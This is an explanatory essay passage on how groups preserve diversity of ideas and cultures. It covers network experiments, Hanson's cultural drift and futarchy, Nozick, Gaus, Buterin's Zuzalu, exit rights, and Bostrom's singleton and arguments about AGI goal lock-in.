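A group may need to share some kinds of information more freely than others. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, separated facts from the theories people build on them. Groups of 16 students had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out an imaginary terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when the attack would happen. Each student started with two clues and could search for more once a minute. Students could also pass clues to their contacts and see their contacts' current answers. They earned money for every minute they had a correct answer registered, but nobody told them which answers were correct.

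Shore and colleagues compared four networks in 51 sessions. They were mainly interested in clustering, which is how many of a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. The table shows estimated differences from the first network, after allowing for practice and each puzzle's difficulty.

| Network | Average contacts | Clustering (0 to 1) | Different theories per group | Group's earnings per minute |
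|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tight groups, loosely linked | 3.5 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Hierarchy of four tight groups | 3.4 | 0.73 | About the same | 26 cents less (could be chance) |
| Tight groups rewired with shortcuts | 3.6 | 0.30 | 6 more | 36 cents less |
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 6 more | 66 cents less |

People in tight groups knew which clues their contacts already had, so they wasted fewer searches finding the same ones. But they also saw the same theories and copied them more often. When they copied, they were more likely than others to copy a wrong answer. Clustering thus increased the variety of facts a group found but reduced the variety of its explanations.

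The tight groups earned the most, probably because this puzzle depended heavily on finding enough clues, but the evidence for their advantage is not strong. People in the ring also had fewer contacts, so clustering is not the only possible reason for their low earnings. The rewired network is a fairer comparison, but its disadvantage was only just statistically significant.

Shore and colleagues suggest that people gathering information should share their raw facts but keep their working theories to themselves for a while. The ten towns could publish their river levels every hour but their flood scheme designs only every few years. They could then avoid measuring the same stretch of river twice without all adopting the same design. Facts and theories may be hard to separate, though, because a town's choice of what to measure reveals something about its theory. A town that starts recording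 soil moisture in the hills probably suspects that the floods begin there.

### Occasional contact

Another way to preserve variety is to let people see one another's solutions less often. In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer gave groups of three people the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Depending on the group, members could see one another's routes in every round, only in some rounds, or never.

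Groups whose members had no contact often found the best route, but their average solution was poor because weaker members never learned of that route. Constant contact improved the average solution but made groups less likely to find the best route. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as those with no contact, and their average solution was also good. Their solutions improved most when members saw one another's work after a period apart.

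The researchers also let some people save their best route and return to it later. Much like constant contact, this raised the average but reduced exploration. People can therefore get stuck on their own earlier work as well as on other people's.

In an experiment that Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd published in 2016, groups of six people mixed ingredients to make virtual medicines. The most valuable medicines required combining discoveries from separate paths of development. When everyone could see everyone else's work, groups tended to follow a single path. Groups whose members worked in smaller subgroups with limited contact were more likely to develop several paths and combine them. Complete isolation would not have worked, because the subgroups needed some contact to combine their discoveries.

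Occasional contact is easier to arrange than an ideal network, because managers rarely control who talks to whom but can decide how often teams present their work. Brackbill and Centola likewise suggest smaller working groups and less frequent meetings. The right interval will depend on the task. Teams need time to develop different ideas before they meet, but if they wait too long, they will waste time on approaches that others have already found to fail.

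### Averaging estimates

Members of some groups don't need to agree on one solution, because someone can average their answers. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. The average guess was within 1% of the true weight.

The errors in such a case follow an exact rule. If θ is the true value, each Bᵢ is one person's estimate and c is the average of the N estimates, then:

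(c − θ)² = (1/N) Σ (Bᵢ − θ)² − (1/N) Σ (Bᵢ − c)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates, measured as variance. Suppose a river will rise by 100 centimetres and three people predict 70, 90 and 125, which average 95. The average individual squared error is about 542 and the diversity is about 517, so the group's squared error is 25.

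Under the rule, groups don't always need to protect diversity. If the three people discuss their predictions and all settle on 95, their diversity falls to zero, but each person's error falls to 25 and the group's error stays the same. If everyone instead copies the most confident member, who said 125, the group's error rises to 625.

According to Centola's review, experiments broadly fit this pattern. An early study concluded that seeing other people's estimates harmed groups by making their opinions more alike. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the group average had not changed significantly and that individuals had become more accurate. In later experiments, groups without a central member usually made their average estimate more accurate by communicating. When one person had far more links than the others, the result depended on whether that person pulled the group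 towards the truth or away from it.

Agreement is less risky for estimates than for rugged problems, because the average of several estimates is often good, but half of one flood scheme combined with half of another may not work at all. In the flood table, a pond scores 6 and a wider channel with pumps scores 9, but building all three scores only 2.

### Who pays for exploration

Even if a group benefits from variety, its members may have little reason to provide it. Suppose a town with pumps could raise its score from 4 to 6 by copying its neighbour's pond. If it spends a year trying something new instead, it gives up those 2 points for a 10% chance of finding the solution that scores 9, which it would then use for five years before conditions change. Its expected gain over the pond is 10% of 3 points a year for five years, or 1.5 points, which is less than the 2 points it gives up. If all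 ten towns would copy the discovery, their combined expected gain is 15 points.

Better communication can make this problem worse. When towns can copy every success immediately, each has a reason to wait for the others to experiment. Brackbill and Centola suggest that organisations could reward people for keeping different solutions, even inferior ones. A difference reward like Wolpert and Tumer's would pay a town for what its discovery adds to the whole group's score. But discoveries are rare, so an unlucky town could experiment for years without being paid. It may be simpler to cover part of the cost of each trial, though the other towns would then have to judge which trials deserve support, and they may prefer ideas that resemble their own.

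Different goals can also keep different solutions in use. A village that loves its meadows will not replace them with a pond just because the pond scores 6 on someone else's measure, so nobody has to hide the pond from the village or pay it to keep the meadows. The other towns may learn from the village's methods, but they will have to check whether methods that preserve meadows also keep houses dry.

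## One world culture or many separate societies

If everyone comes to want the same things, the world loses the variety that comes from different values, like the village's love of its meadows. Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, thinks this has largely happened across the world and that civilisation may decline as a result. He calls the problem cultural drift. He has considered two opposite remedies: a government that steers culture towards a long-term goal, and a return to many separate cultures.

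### Hanson's argument

Hanson sets out the problem in *Our Big Oops*, starting from the view that humans owe their success to copying one another. Groups with useful habits grew or attracted imitators, so these habits accumulated even when nobody knew why they worked. Hanson calls a culture adaptive, in the biologist's sense, if it helps the people who hold it survive and leave descendants.

Cultures stay adaptive only if they differ from one another and the poorly adapted ones fail or lose members. This has to happen fast enough to make up for changes in the world that stop old habits from working, and for changes that arise within cultures for reasons unrelated to survival.

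Hanson thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world's population doubled about once every thousand years, so people's surroundings changed slowly. There were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those that had picked up harmful habits.

In his account, nations then absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single elite world culture has since absorbed most of the differences between nations. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. People admire activists who change social norms, and peace and wealth mean that cultures rarely die out. The main selection pressure left is the difference in how many children groups have, which takes centuries to have much effect.

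A simple model shows why both variety and selection matter. Suppose every culture's norms change at random once a generation. One change in four raises the culture's adaptiveness score by 1 point, and the other three lower it by 1, because random changes to something that works usually make it worse. When selection occurs, the culture with the best score replaces all the others.

| Number of cultures | When selection occurs | Average change after ten generations |
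|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | −5.0 |
| 2 | Every generation | −1.3 |
| 10 | Every generation | +8.9 |
| 10 | Once, after ten generations | −0.6 |

Hanson applies the argument only to norms that are hard for one person to change, such as when people marry or how they gain status. A company can try a new machine without asking anyone else, and he accepts that innovation in technology and business is faster than ever.

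The model leaves out deliberate correction. If the single culture noticed and reversed two-thirds of its harmful changes, it would stop declining, and if it reversed more, it would improve even without competitors. Whether it declines therefore depends partly on how well it can recognise its own mistakes with no other culture to compare itself with.

### How much variety is left

"A single world culture" seems an exaggeration, because rich countries still differ a great deal in some of the norms that concern Hanson. Women in Israel have about three children on average, while women in South Korea have fewer than one. Countries also differ in their divorce laws, how religious they are and whether old people live with their children.

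But counting cultures can be misleading, because ten cultures that all make the same change in each generation do no better than one. Birth rates, for example, have fallen in most of the world. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a sympathetic critic who interviewed Hanson, says that people who enjoy foreign food and festivals are often very intolerant of different norms about marriage and parenting. It also describes how the French state suppressed regional languages, so that some grandchildren no longer spoke their grandparents' language. A loss of variety is therefore plausible, although nobody has shown how much variety a world needs.

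Selection may also be stronger than Hanson's argument implies. A culture's habits can disappear without the culture dying, because its people can copy a more successful neighbour. Hanson replies that people mostly copy those with high status, and that the signs of status are also drifting. A society that admires long education and late marriage will spread both, whether or not they help it last.

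### Fertility as evidence

Falling birth rates are Hanson's clearest example of a harmful trend. He also suggests rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and excessive spending on education and medicine. Each of these has other possible explanations, and some people would dispute that the spending is excessive.

Contraception, pensions and expensive housing could also explain falling fertility. These explanations do not refute Hanson's theory, because it covers norms that fail to keep up with new conditions as well as norms that change at random. But that breadth makes the theory hard to test, since falling fertility fits it in both cases. A lasting recovery in birth rates in cultures where they are now low would be better evidence against it.

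Low fertility could even result from strong selection among ideas. People now learn norms from teachers, friends and screens as well as from parents. A norm that leads people to have fewer children can spread if they use the time they save to persuade others to adopt it. In that case, adding more cultures would not help much unless they could also keep such norms out.

Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to nearly stop. He relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the number of people looking for new ideas. If the population fell by 1% every year forever, the total years lived by everyone from now on would be only 100 times this year's population, which would limit how many more ideas people could produce.

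*Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Jones did not present his results as a forecast. It also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution and think research institutions and formal education have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson answers that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. Unless better institutions kept improving, they would only delay the limit in Jones's model, but a delay of a century or two would give birth rates time to recover.

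Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people, but he doubts that it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years before innovation declines. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds this doubt too pessimistic, and AI progress since then has strengthened that criticism. But even if AI kept the economy growing, that alone would not correct harmful norms.

In the longer run, Hanson expects small, religious, high-fertility groups to take over. His examples are the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, and the Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology. Both populations have been doubling about every twenty years. At this rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would grow to about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. If they doubled every forty years instead, they would number only about 70 million after 300 years. Hanson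 thinks whoever took over would eventually become rich and peaceful, create another world culture and start drifting again.

### Whether "adaptive" means good

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since cultural evolution would apparently be working as it should if the Amish replaced everyone else. Hanson says that people should look at their culture from outside, but he worries about losing things like liberal values and open inquiry, which matter mainly to people who already value them.

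Hanson replied that this was the point, because people value things in their culture that will disappear if a very different culture replaces it, and the outside view lets them see the threat. He compared them to Romans who liked Roman culture and should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. *Our Big Oops* similarly argues to people who care about other goals that a lineage has to survive before it can achieve anything else.

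This reply works, but it treats adaptiveness as a means rather than a standard of what is good. A culture can become more adaptive by treating outsiders cruelly or by giving women no choice about having children. Hanson suggests that people have been returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and democracy and less war, work and religion. Many readers would call several of these changes progress, even if they lower the birth rate.

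People who value a culture for reasons other than its adaptiveness only need it to be adaptive enough to last. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that their reasoning may be circular, because protecting parts of a culture from natural selection means resisting the process that is supposed to keep cultures healthy. It isn't circular if they accept some changes, such as earlier marriage, to preserve what they value, such as free inquiry. They then have to judge for themselves which changes are worth making, because selection can't determine that.

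### A futarchy with a sacred goal

*A Governance Innovation Crisis* describes two ways culture can stay adaptive. In what Hanson calls "dumb" evolution, variety and selection keep culture adaptive. In "managed" evolution, each culture deliberately pursues a goal that is close enough to adaptation.

Hanson's preferred version of managed evolution is a futarchy with an unusual measure of welfare. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he suggests that a large country or group of countries give perhaps 30% of the weight in this measure to a long-term "sacred" goal that would be out of reach if civilisation collapsed. Candidates include the date by which a million people live in space and the date when people achieve immortality. The other 70% would go to ordinary aims such as peace, income and leisure. Hanson wants a sacred goal because people may be proud to make sacrifices for one, whereas they might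 abandon an ordinary goal once it required large sacrifices.

Suppose a proposal would raise the ordinary part of the measure by 2 points, but traders expect it to delay settlement in space and lower the settlement part by 5. If the settlement part has a 30% weight, the total changes by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1, so the government rejects the proposal. With a 20% weight, the total rises by 0.6 and the government adopts it. The decision also depends on how many points a ten-year delay subtracts, so someone has to choose the units as well as the weight. Hanson would use early test markets to find the goal and weight most likely to prevent collapse.

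A government could instead measure how well policies serve the values people hold at the time. Hanson argues in *Culture As A Cruel Master* that this would fail because a measure updated every few years would change along with the culture, and the markets would help people pursue whatever they had drifted into wanting. In a country that came to value childlessness, for example, futarchy would make childlessness easier.

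Hanson thinks a world government permanently tied to a simple measure such as population, energy use or GDP would probably stop the drift. But he expects many people to object that such measures leave out too much of what they care about. He would like a fixed statement of values that people will still accept after their culture changes, but admits that it is hard to see what that statement could be.

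The sacred goal attempts a compromise, but the difficulty remains. If voters can replace the goal, they may drop it when they no longer find it sacred, and if they can't, they must keep it even if they later have good reasons to change it. The goal is also a proxy for a lasting civilisation. A government could put a million people in space sooner by ruining the economy on Earth, and once they were there, the goal would no longer guide anything.

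Hanson doubts that even futarchy is ready for this task, because experts know little about how policy changes culture. He suggests practising on companies, whose cultures also decay. By his figures, firms last less than twenty years in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and two-thirds of their attempts to change their culture fail. He would set up linked markets on a firm's policies, measures of its culture and its share price. A trader who understood staff morale could bet on how a new pay scheme would affect it without working out how morale affects the share price.

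A reader objected that firms may enter the index partly through good luck, which then runs out. The comparison also partly supports the opposite remedy. Hanson says the average firm has a good culture only because new firms keep replacing old ones. By his account, then, firms stay healthy mostly through variety and selection, and rarely through management.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson warns that futarchy could make the problem worse. If governments became much better at achieving goals, people would give them more to do, and countries might merge into larger alliances or even a world government, leaving less competition and so less cultural evolution. A society with a harmful goal would also harm itself faster. Hanson still expects more competent government to be adaptive in the long run, because some societies would choose good goals and do very well, though he thinks the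 transition could be painful. But this depends on having several societies with different goals, because no other society would be left to replace a single world government that chose badly.

### Bringing back insular cultures

The alternative is to restore undirected cultural evolution by dividing the world into many small groups with different norms and little contact. Nobody would have to agree on a goal or understand how culture works, but most groups would have to suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, and some would fail. Hanson thinks this would help with cultural drift but would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation.

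Groups could compromise by sharing technology but keeping separate norms, as the ten towns might share river levels but not flood designs. The Amish do something like this when each community decides which devices to allow. This takes constant effort because many technologies change norms, as when a phone that brings weather forecasts to a farm also brings outside ideas about dating.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds that other values rule out nearly every way to create such groups. If a government subsidises unusual communities, their children will join the wider culture unless the communities are very insular, in which case the public will call them cults. National law also governs much of family life and education, which leaves little room for local norms.

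Hanson treats separate cultures mainly as a source of variety for selection to work on. Liberal defenders of separate societies want them so that people can live as they choose, which leads to a different kind of selection. If people can move freely, the societies they like will grow, but those societies may not be able to last on their own. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, grew to several thousand members in nineteenth-century America by attracting converts and taking in children, and have since almost died out. A pleasant city with few births can likewise keep growing as long as people elsewhere raise children who want to move there.

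### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that no single kind of society could be best for everyone. He asks readers to imagine that anyone can create a world with any inhabitants they like, and that everyone in it is free to leave and create another. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

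A tyrant's world would not be stable, because his subjects would leave. No one could take more from a group than they added to it, either. Suppose ten farmers grow 100 sacks of grain and would grow 112 with an eleventh, so the newcomer adds 12. If the newcomer demands 15, the others would be left with only 97 and would refuse. If they offer 8, another group that would also gain 12 from the newcomer can offer 9. Competition pushes the offer up towards 12.

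For the real world, Nozick proposes a framework in which people may start a community or join any that will accept them. Although the framework is libertarian, a community within it could ban alcohol or hold all property in common, provided that members joined voluntarily and could leave. He expects people to find good communities by trying many and abandoning those that don't suit them, because nobody knows enough to design the best one in advance.

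Nozick acknowledges that real communities can harm one another, that moving is costly and that people may not know what is available elsewhere. His model is also harsh for people who can contribute little. In the imaginary version, a sick man could create a world full of people who would enjoy caring for him. In reality, he may be free to join any community but find that none will accept him.

### Gaus on searching without an agreed ideal

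The philosopher Gerald Gaus gives a different reason for diversity in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He treats the search for a just society as a rugged problem, because laws and customs interact. People can judge societies similar to their own fairly well, but know much less about how very different ones would work. A society that pursues a distant ideal may therefore give up reliable improvements nearby for something that turns out to be a mistake.

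Suppose a country scores 60 for justice and a modest reform would certainly raise this to 65. Its philosophers describe an ideal that would score 90, but if the country pursues it, there is a 70% chance that they are wrong and it will end up at 50. The expected score from pursuing the ideal is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62, so the modest reform is better. Different numbers could easily favour the ideal, but Gaus argues that nobody knows the real ones.

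Gaus argues that people with different perspectives search better together because they see different options as close to one another. In the earlier flood example, a town with just a pond was stuck at 6. Someone who saw the choice as storing water or moving it away would treat a wider channel and pumps as a single option, and could go from 6 to 9 in one step. Gaus takes this idea from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who published a theorem on how diverse groups can outperform groups of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions.

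The flood example works because everyone scores solutions the same way. Gaus recognises that people who see the world differently enough to find new solutions often also disagree about what counts as a solution. A religious commune may discover a way of life that its members consider nearly perfect but its neighbours find stifling. Members of the problem-solving groups in the experiments shared a goal, so the results don't settle how much communities that disagree in this way can learn from one another.

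His answer is an open society with no agreed ideal. Its members share, and hold one another to, only those moral rules that each can accept for their own reasons. They can then learn from one another where their standards overlap. For example, an atheist town might learn from how a religious commune cares for old people without adopting its prayers. This is a good case against making everyone pursue one ideal of justice, but it is not evidence that a world of very separate communities would find better ideals.

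### Buterin and the Zuzalu experiment

Most of this literature is theoretical, but some people have tried founding new communities. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, organised one called Zuzalu in Montenegro in 2023. About 200 people interested in subjects such as Ethereum, AI and longevity lived together for two months. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, published in Palladium, he connects the idea to earlier writers such as Michel Maffesoli, a French sociologist who argued in 1988 that groups based on common interests would become more important than those based on blood or birthplace.

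In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), Buterin draws several lessons from the experiment. With 200 people, smaller subcultures formed, which made the place more interesting than a uniform group would have. Two months was long enough for it to feel like ordinary life rather than a holiday. But short rentals were expensive, it was hard to build anything distinctive for a few weeks, and seriously involving local people would have meant returning for years.

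A follow-up event in Istanbul had about 300 full-time residents, according to Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source projects. Buterin then encouraged others to run their own gatherings. Groups that disagreed could split, as Vitalia, one of these offshoots, did. This worked well for short events, but Buterin noticed that over time the gatherings became shorter, smaller and more alike, until they were close to ordinary conferences. Interest in new forms of government and legal independence also faded. This is one observer's impression of a small movement, but it fits Hanson's worry that new communities slide back into the wider culture.

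In response, Buterin proposes building permanent "hubs" where a group can live by its values every day. For instance, a group that cares about health could run its own restaurant. He thinks a remote hub needs more than 100 people. Longyearbyen, an Arctic town of about 2,600, has a school, a hospital, an airport and about ten restaurants. Próspera, a semi-independent zone in Honduras with about 100 residents, had only one restaurant within walking distance of where he stayed.

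Buterin distinguishes "tribes", which develop their own culture, from "zones", which try out new laws. Próspera, for example, is a zone testing a system in which a business can avoid many regulations if an insurer agrees to pay for any harm it causes. The idea depends on competition between insurers, but so far the only insurer is one the zone runs itself. He expects tribes and zones to stay mostly separate but work together, because building a community and negotiating with a government take different skills.

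He calls himself a pluralist and argues that people with radical ideas should try them in a small place that others can choose to join, instead of taking over a whole country. A failed experiment would then harm few people. He does not expect most people to join a tribe or live in a zone. We can learn little from Zuzalu about the hardest parts of running a society, because adults who choose to spend two months together don't need to agree on how to raise children, support the sick or divide property after a divorce.

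### Children and the cost of leaving

All these proposals rely on exit, a member's ability to leave a group without too much hardship. Children never chose their community and can't leave it on their own. Nozick thought that they must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he saw that parents might consider it essential to keep them from learning. This is a particular problem for Hanson's insular cultures, which preserve their differences by keeping their children from joining the wider world.

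In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the children's own wishes should count. A teenager who wants to become a doctor will find it much harder to leave the community without a high-school education. But requiring every child to attend the same kind of school is one of the ways nations wiped out local cultures.

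The conflict may be less severe for groups with many children. If couples have five children on average, the group can keep its numbers steady even if 60% of the children leave, because the two who stay replace their parents. If couples have two children, nearly all of them must stay or the group has to recruit. A high-fertility community could therefore give its children a decent education and a real choice about whether to stay, and still preserve its way of life. It would grow more slowly, which its leaders might dislike.

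Adults may also be unable to afford to leave. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), former members of a Hutterite colony, a Christian community that owns all its property in common, asked for a share of its assets. They had worked there for years, but the colony had expelled them after they joined another church. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. A right to a full share could force a colony to sell land whenever several members left. A smaller guaranteed payment, perhaps enough to live on for a year, would protect people who leave without bankrupting those who stay.

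A person who leaves also needs somewhere to go. Buterin points out in *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category* that Americans can enter most countries easily, whereas Indians need visas for much of the world. He suggests that governments approve a whole community for a fixed number of visas, so that its members don't have to apply separately. Members could also agree to move together once enough of them accepted the same destination, so that they would leave fewer friends behind. But if the right to live in a country depends on membership, the community can use the threat of deportation to keep members from leaving, so the visas would need to remain valid for some time after a member left.

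### Oppressive communities

Chandran Kukathas goes further than most liberals in accepting communities that treat their members badly. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a sea of mutual toleration containing many islands, each with its own authority. He argues that the state should keep the peace between these communities without imposing its own view of justice inside them. Members must be free to leave, but he thinks they can have that freedom even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. He accepts that this would mean tolerating some communities that deny their children schooling or ordinary medical care.

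His main defence is that a state with the power to correct every community is more dangerous than the communities are. Officials can be wrong about what is good for people, and their mistakes affect everyone. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families, often believing that this would benefit the children.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that those who most need to leave a community are often least able to. A girl who receives little education and marries young may have no money or work experience, and may lose her children if she leaves. The threat to leave also gives the most influence to members who are rich or can easily find work, so a community can respond to it without treating anyone else better.

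Kukathas is right to compare abusive communities with real states rather than perfect ones. But a state can have limited powers over communities without controlling how they live. It could forbid violence and confinement, require basic schooling and medical care for children, and let outsiders visit to tell members about their rights. Some communities might still be unfair under these rules, but members could more easily decide for themselves whether to stay, and the community would be free to keep its religion, dress and most of its customs.

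### Conflict and the common rules

Communities can also harm people outside them. One may pollute a shared river, refuse vaccines during an epidemic or train an army. Nozick noted that some utopians want to persuade everyone to live their way, while others are willing to force them. His framework can include the first group but has to stop the second.

Someone has to make and enforce the common rules, and a simple majority vote may not protect those rules for long. Suppose a group that rejects the right to leave makes up 5% of the population and doubles every twenty years while everyone else's numbers stay the same. It would become a majority in about 85 years. A constitution could require a larger majority to change the most important rules, but this would also make mistakes in those rules harder to correct.

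Buterin's zones would rely on existing states to enforce their rules, and those states can later withdraw their support. Próspera, a zone in Honduras, pays the country 12% of its tax revenue, but the Honduran congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's backers have claimed more than $10 billion in an international arbitration case. Hondurans had good reason to want a say over a zone on their territory, though its residents were also justified in relying on the promises made to them. Buterin proposes letting each new government adjust a zone's privileges moderately but not abolish them suddenly. He also warns that a community may ask for independence for a harmless purpose and later use it for another, which would damage its host's reputation abroad.

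Communities could enforce some rules together without a superior authority, as the farmers of Valencia do through their water court. Judges from other communities could hear each complaint, and the other communities could refuse to trade with one that ignored the verdict. That might be enough to deal with a polluted river. This arrangement would fail against a community stronger than the others combined, or one that prevented its members from reaching the court. An authority able to stop any community in the world would come close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, and the communities would need protection against it.

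## A single world authority and the permanence of its goals

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at its highest level. This could be a world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of the leading powers or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also includes a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. A singleton could still leave most decisions to local communities. Bostrom argues for having one because competition or a single catastrophe might otherwise destroy everything those communities want to protect.

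### Selection against what people value

Robin Hanson fears that cultures now compete too little to weed out harmful norms. Bostrom (2004) worries in *The Future of Human Evolution* about what strong competition would favour. People enjoy music, jokes and friendship partly because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive or reproduce, but it may not always help.

His main scenario assumes that people can scan a brain and run it as software. Such a mind, called an upload, could copy itself almost instantly and hire specialised programs to do its accounts, write its letters and eventually make its personal decisions. More efficient competitors would gradually replace uploads that preferred to do these things themselves. The result could be a rich and complicated economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work.

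Small differences in growth take a long time to matter today. If the wealth of people who make time for leisure grows by 2% a year and that of people who only work and invest grows by 2.5%, the second group needs about 940 years to go from 1% of the total to half. Copying uploads could make this much faster. If one kind of upload doubled its numbers every 10 days and another every 15 days, the faster kind would go from 1% of the population to half in about 200 days, as long as it could find enough computers.

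Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. His argument that only a singleton could prevent it has four premises:

1. Some of the things people value, perhaps including consciousness, make a competitor less efficient.
2. Competitors without these traits will appear and will pass on the lack of them.
3. Competition will last long enough for small advantages to add up, and those who fall behind will be unable to protect what they have.
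4. No group smaller than the whole world can change the outcome.

It is uncertain how much of a disadvantage valued traits would be. Animals and people often signal their quality through displays that seem useless, such as a peacock's tail, and art might survive as such a signal. Bostrom answers that advanced beings could hire auditors to inspect one another instead, much as a bank asks for a customer's statements and ignores their expensive watch.

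Delegation to AI may be a stronger objection. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) can serve any goal equally well, a group's values may hardly affect its ability to compete. A group that loves music could run the same factories as one that doesn't. It would fall behind only by the amount it spent on music, and it could postpone most of that spending until its position was safe.

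Selection might favour some admirable values. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) notes that people who care about others in the distant future will probably save more than people who want to consume now, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. But people can also save patiently to advance a cruel ideology.

Preventing less desirable competitors from appearing seems impractical. Error-checking could stop random changes when uploads copy themselves, but minds also change as they learn and combine new abilities. Bostrom thinks only a completely static society could prevent this, and he doesn't want one. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to get ahead.

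People will disagree about whether a shrinking share is a loss. Bostrom counts it as a disaster even if the number of music lovers doesn't fall, because others would take space and energy that the music lovers could have put to better use. Anyone who wants the universe to contain as much joy as possible will agree. A religious village that only wants to keep its valley may not mind who settles the next galaxy, provided nobody can take the valley. Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold against much stronger neighbours, who could seize the land or get the law changed.

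A single country could protect conscious workers by subsidising them and taxing businesses that outsource everything. But it would then grow more slowly than countries that cared only about output, and competition between countries would select against it. Whether it could survive depends on military technology. If a small territory can hold off a much larger attacker, the country can survive despite its inefficiency. Otherwise, it will need allies or a rule that binds everyone.

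### Technologies that a small group could use

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a more immediate reason for a world authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. Most inventions so far have been useful or mixed, but a future one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If a few people could have built them from household supplies, the world's cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

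The argument rests on the assumptions that research continues, that such an invention is possible and that at least one of the many people able to use it would do so. It also depends on states still being unable to watch everyone and no authority being able to control every state. Bostrom concludes that survival would then require both much more thorough policing and effective global government. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledges how dangerous it could be in the wrong hands.

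Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Nobody has drawn one so far, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because people in a civilisation that had drawn one would probably not have survived.

Suppose 10,000 groups could each destroy civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The table shows how far policing would reduce the risk.

| Policing | Risk per year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
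|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Stops 99% of attempts, but only in countries with 95% of the groups | 0.06% | 6% | 45% |
| Stops 99% of attempts everywhere | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Partial coordination removes most of the risk, but the few countries outside the agreement then account for more than four-fifths of what remains. Their share would be larger if dangerous groups moved there.

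Extending the policing to every country lowers the risk over a century from 6% to 1%. If this required an authority with more than a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and a permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, partial coordination would be better over that century. Over a thousand years, the authority would reduce the risk by about 35 percentage points, which could justify a much larger chance of tyranny. But this justification holds only if the danger lasts, and better defences might remove it sooner.

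### Whether treaties would be enough

Treaties can work without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all the main chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers could find substitutes, and countries had little to gain from cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was less successful. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining.

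A treaty on a black-ball technology would therefore need inspectors with access to every country and a way to deal with governments that refused. States that set this up would have gone some way towards forming a singleton, because Bostrom's definition includes stable alliances. Such a broad definition makes it easier to accept the claim that only a singleton would be enough, but it also makes the claim less informative. The practical question is how few powers the authority could have and still do its job. An authority that inspected laboratories and limited the copying of uploads could leave religion, family life and most laws to local groups.

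Even an authority with few powers would need enough force to overcome any opponent, and it could use that force to take more powers. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming "global and permanent".

### How an authority could preserve its goals

Past attempts to make a regime permanent have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. Other regimes ended because a leader died, a new technology changed people's values, or soldiers refused to defend the government. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes of change. They claim that an institution controlling most of the world's economic and military power could pursue the same goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

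The institution would first need a precise record of its goal. Written laws are not enough, since lawmakers can't foresee every case, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. With AGI, the institution could store a whole artificial mind that had discussed the goal at length with its founders, and start a fresh copy of that mind whenever a difficult case arose.

Extra copies would protect the record from damage. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong about one time in 3,400 with three copies, one in 100,000 with five and one in 80 million with nine. The institution could compare the copies regularly, replace damaged ones and keep them in different places so that no local disaster could destroy them all.

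A perfect record does not guarantee that the AI systems acting on it will stay loyal. They have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn may change how they understand the goal. Suppose the founders want to preserve democracy, and people later find ways to merge their minds. After years of studying merged minds, an AI system might decide that each merged mind should have only one vote, however many people it contains.

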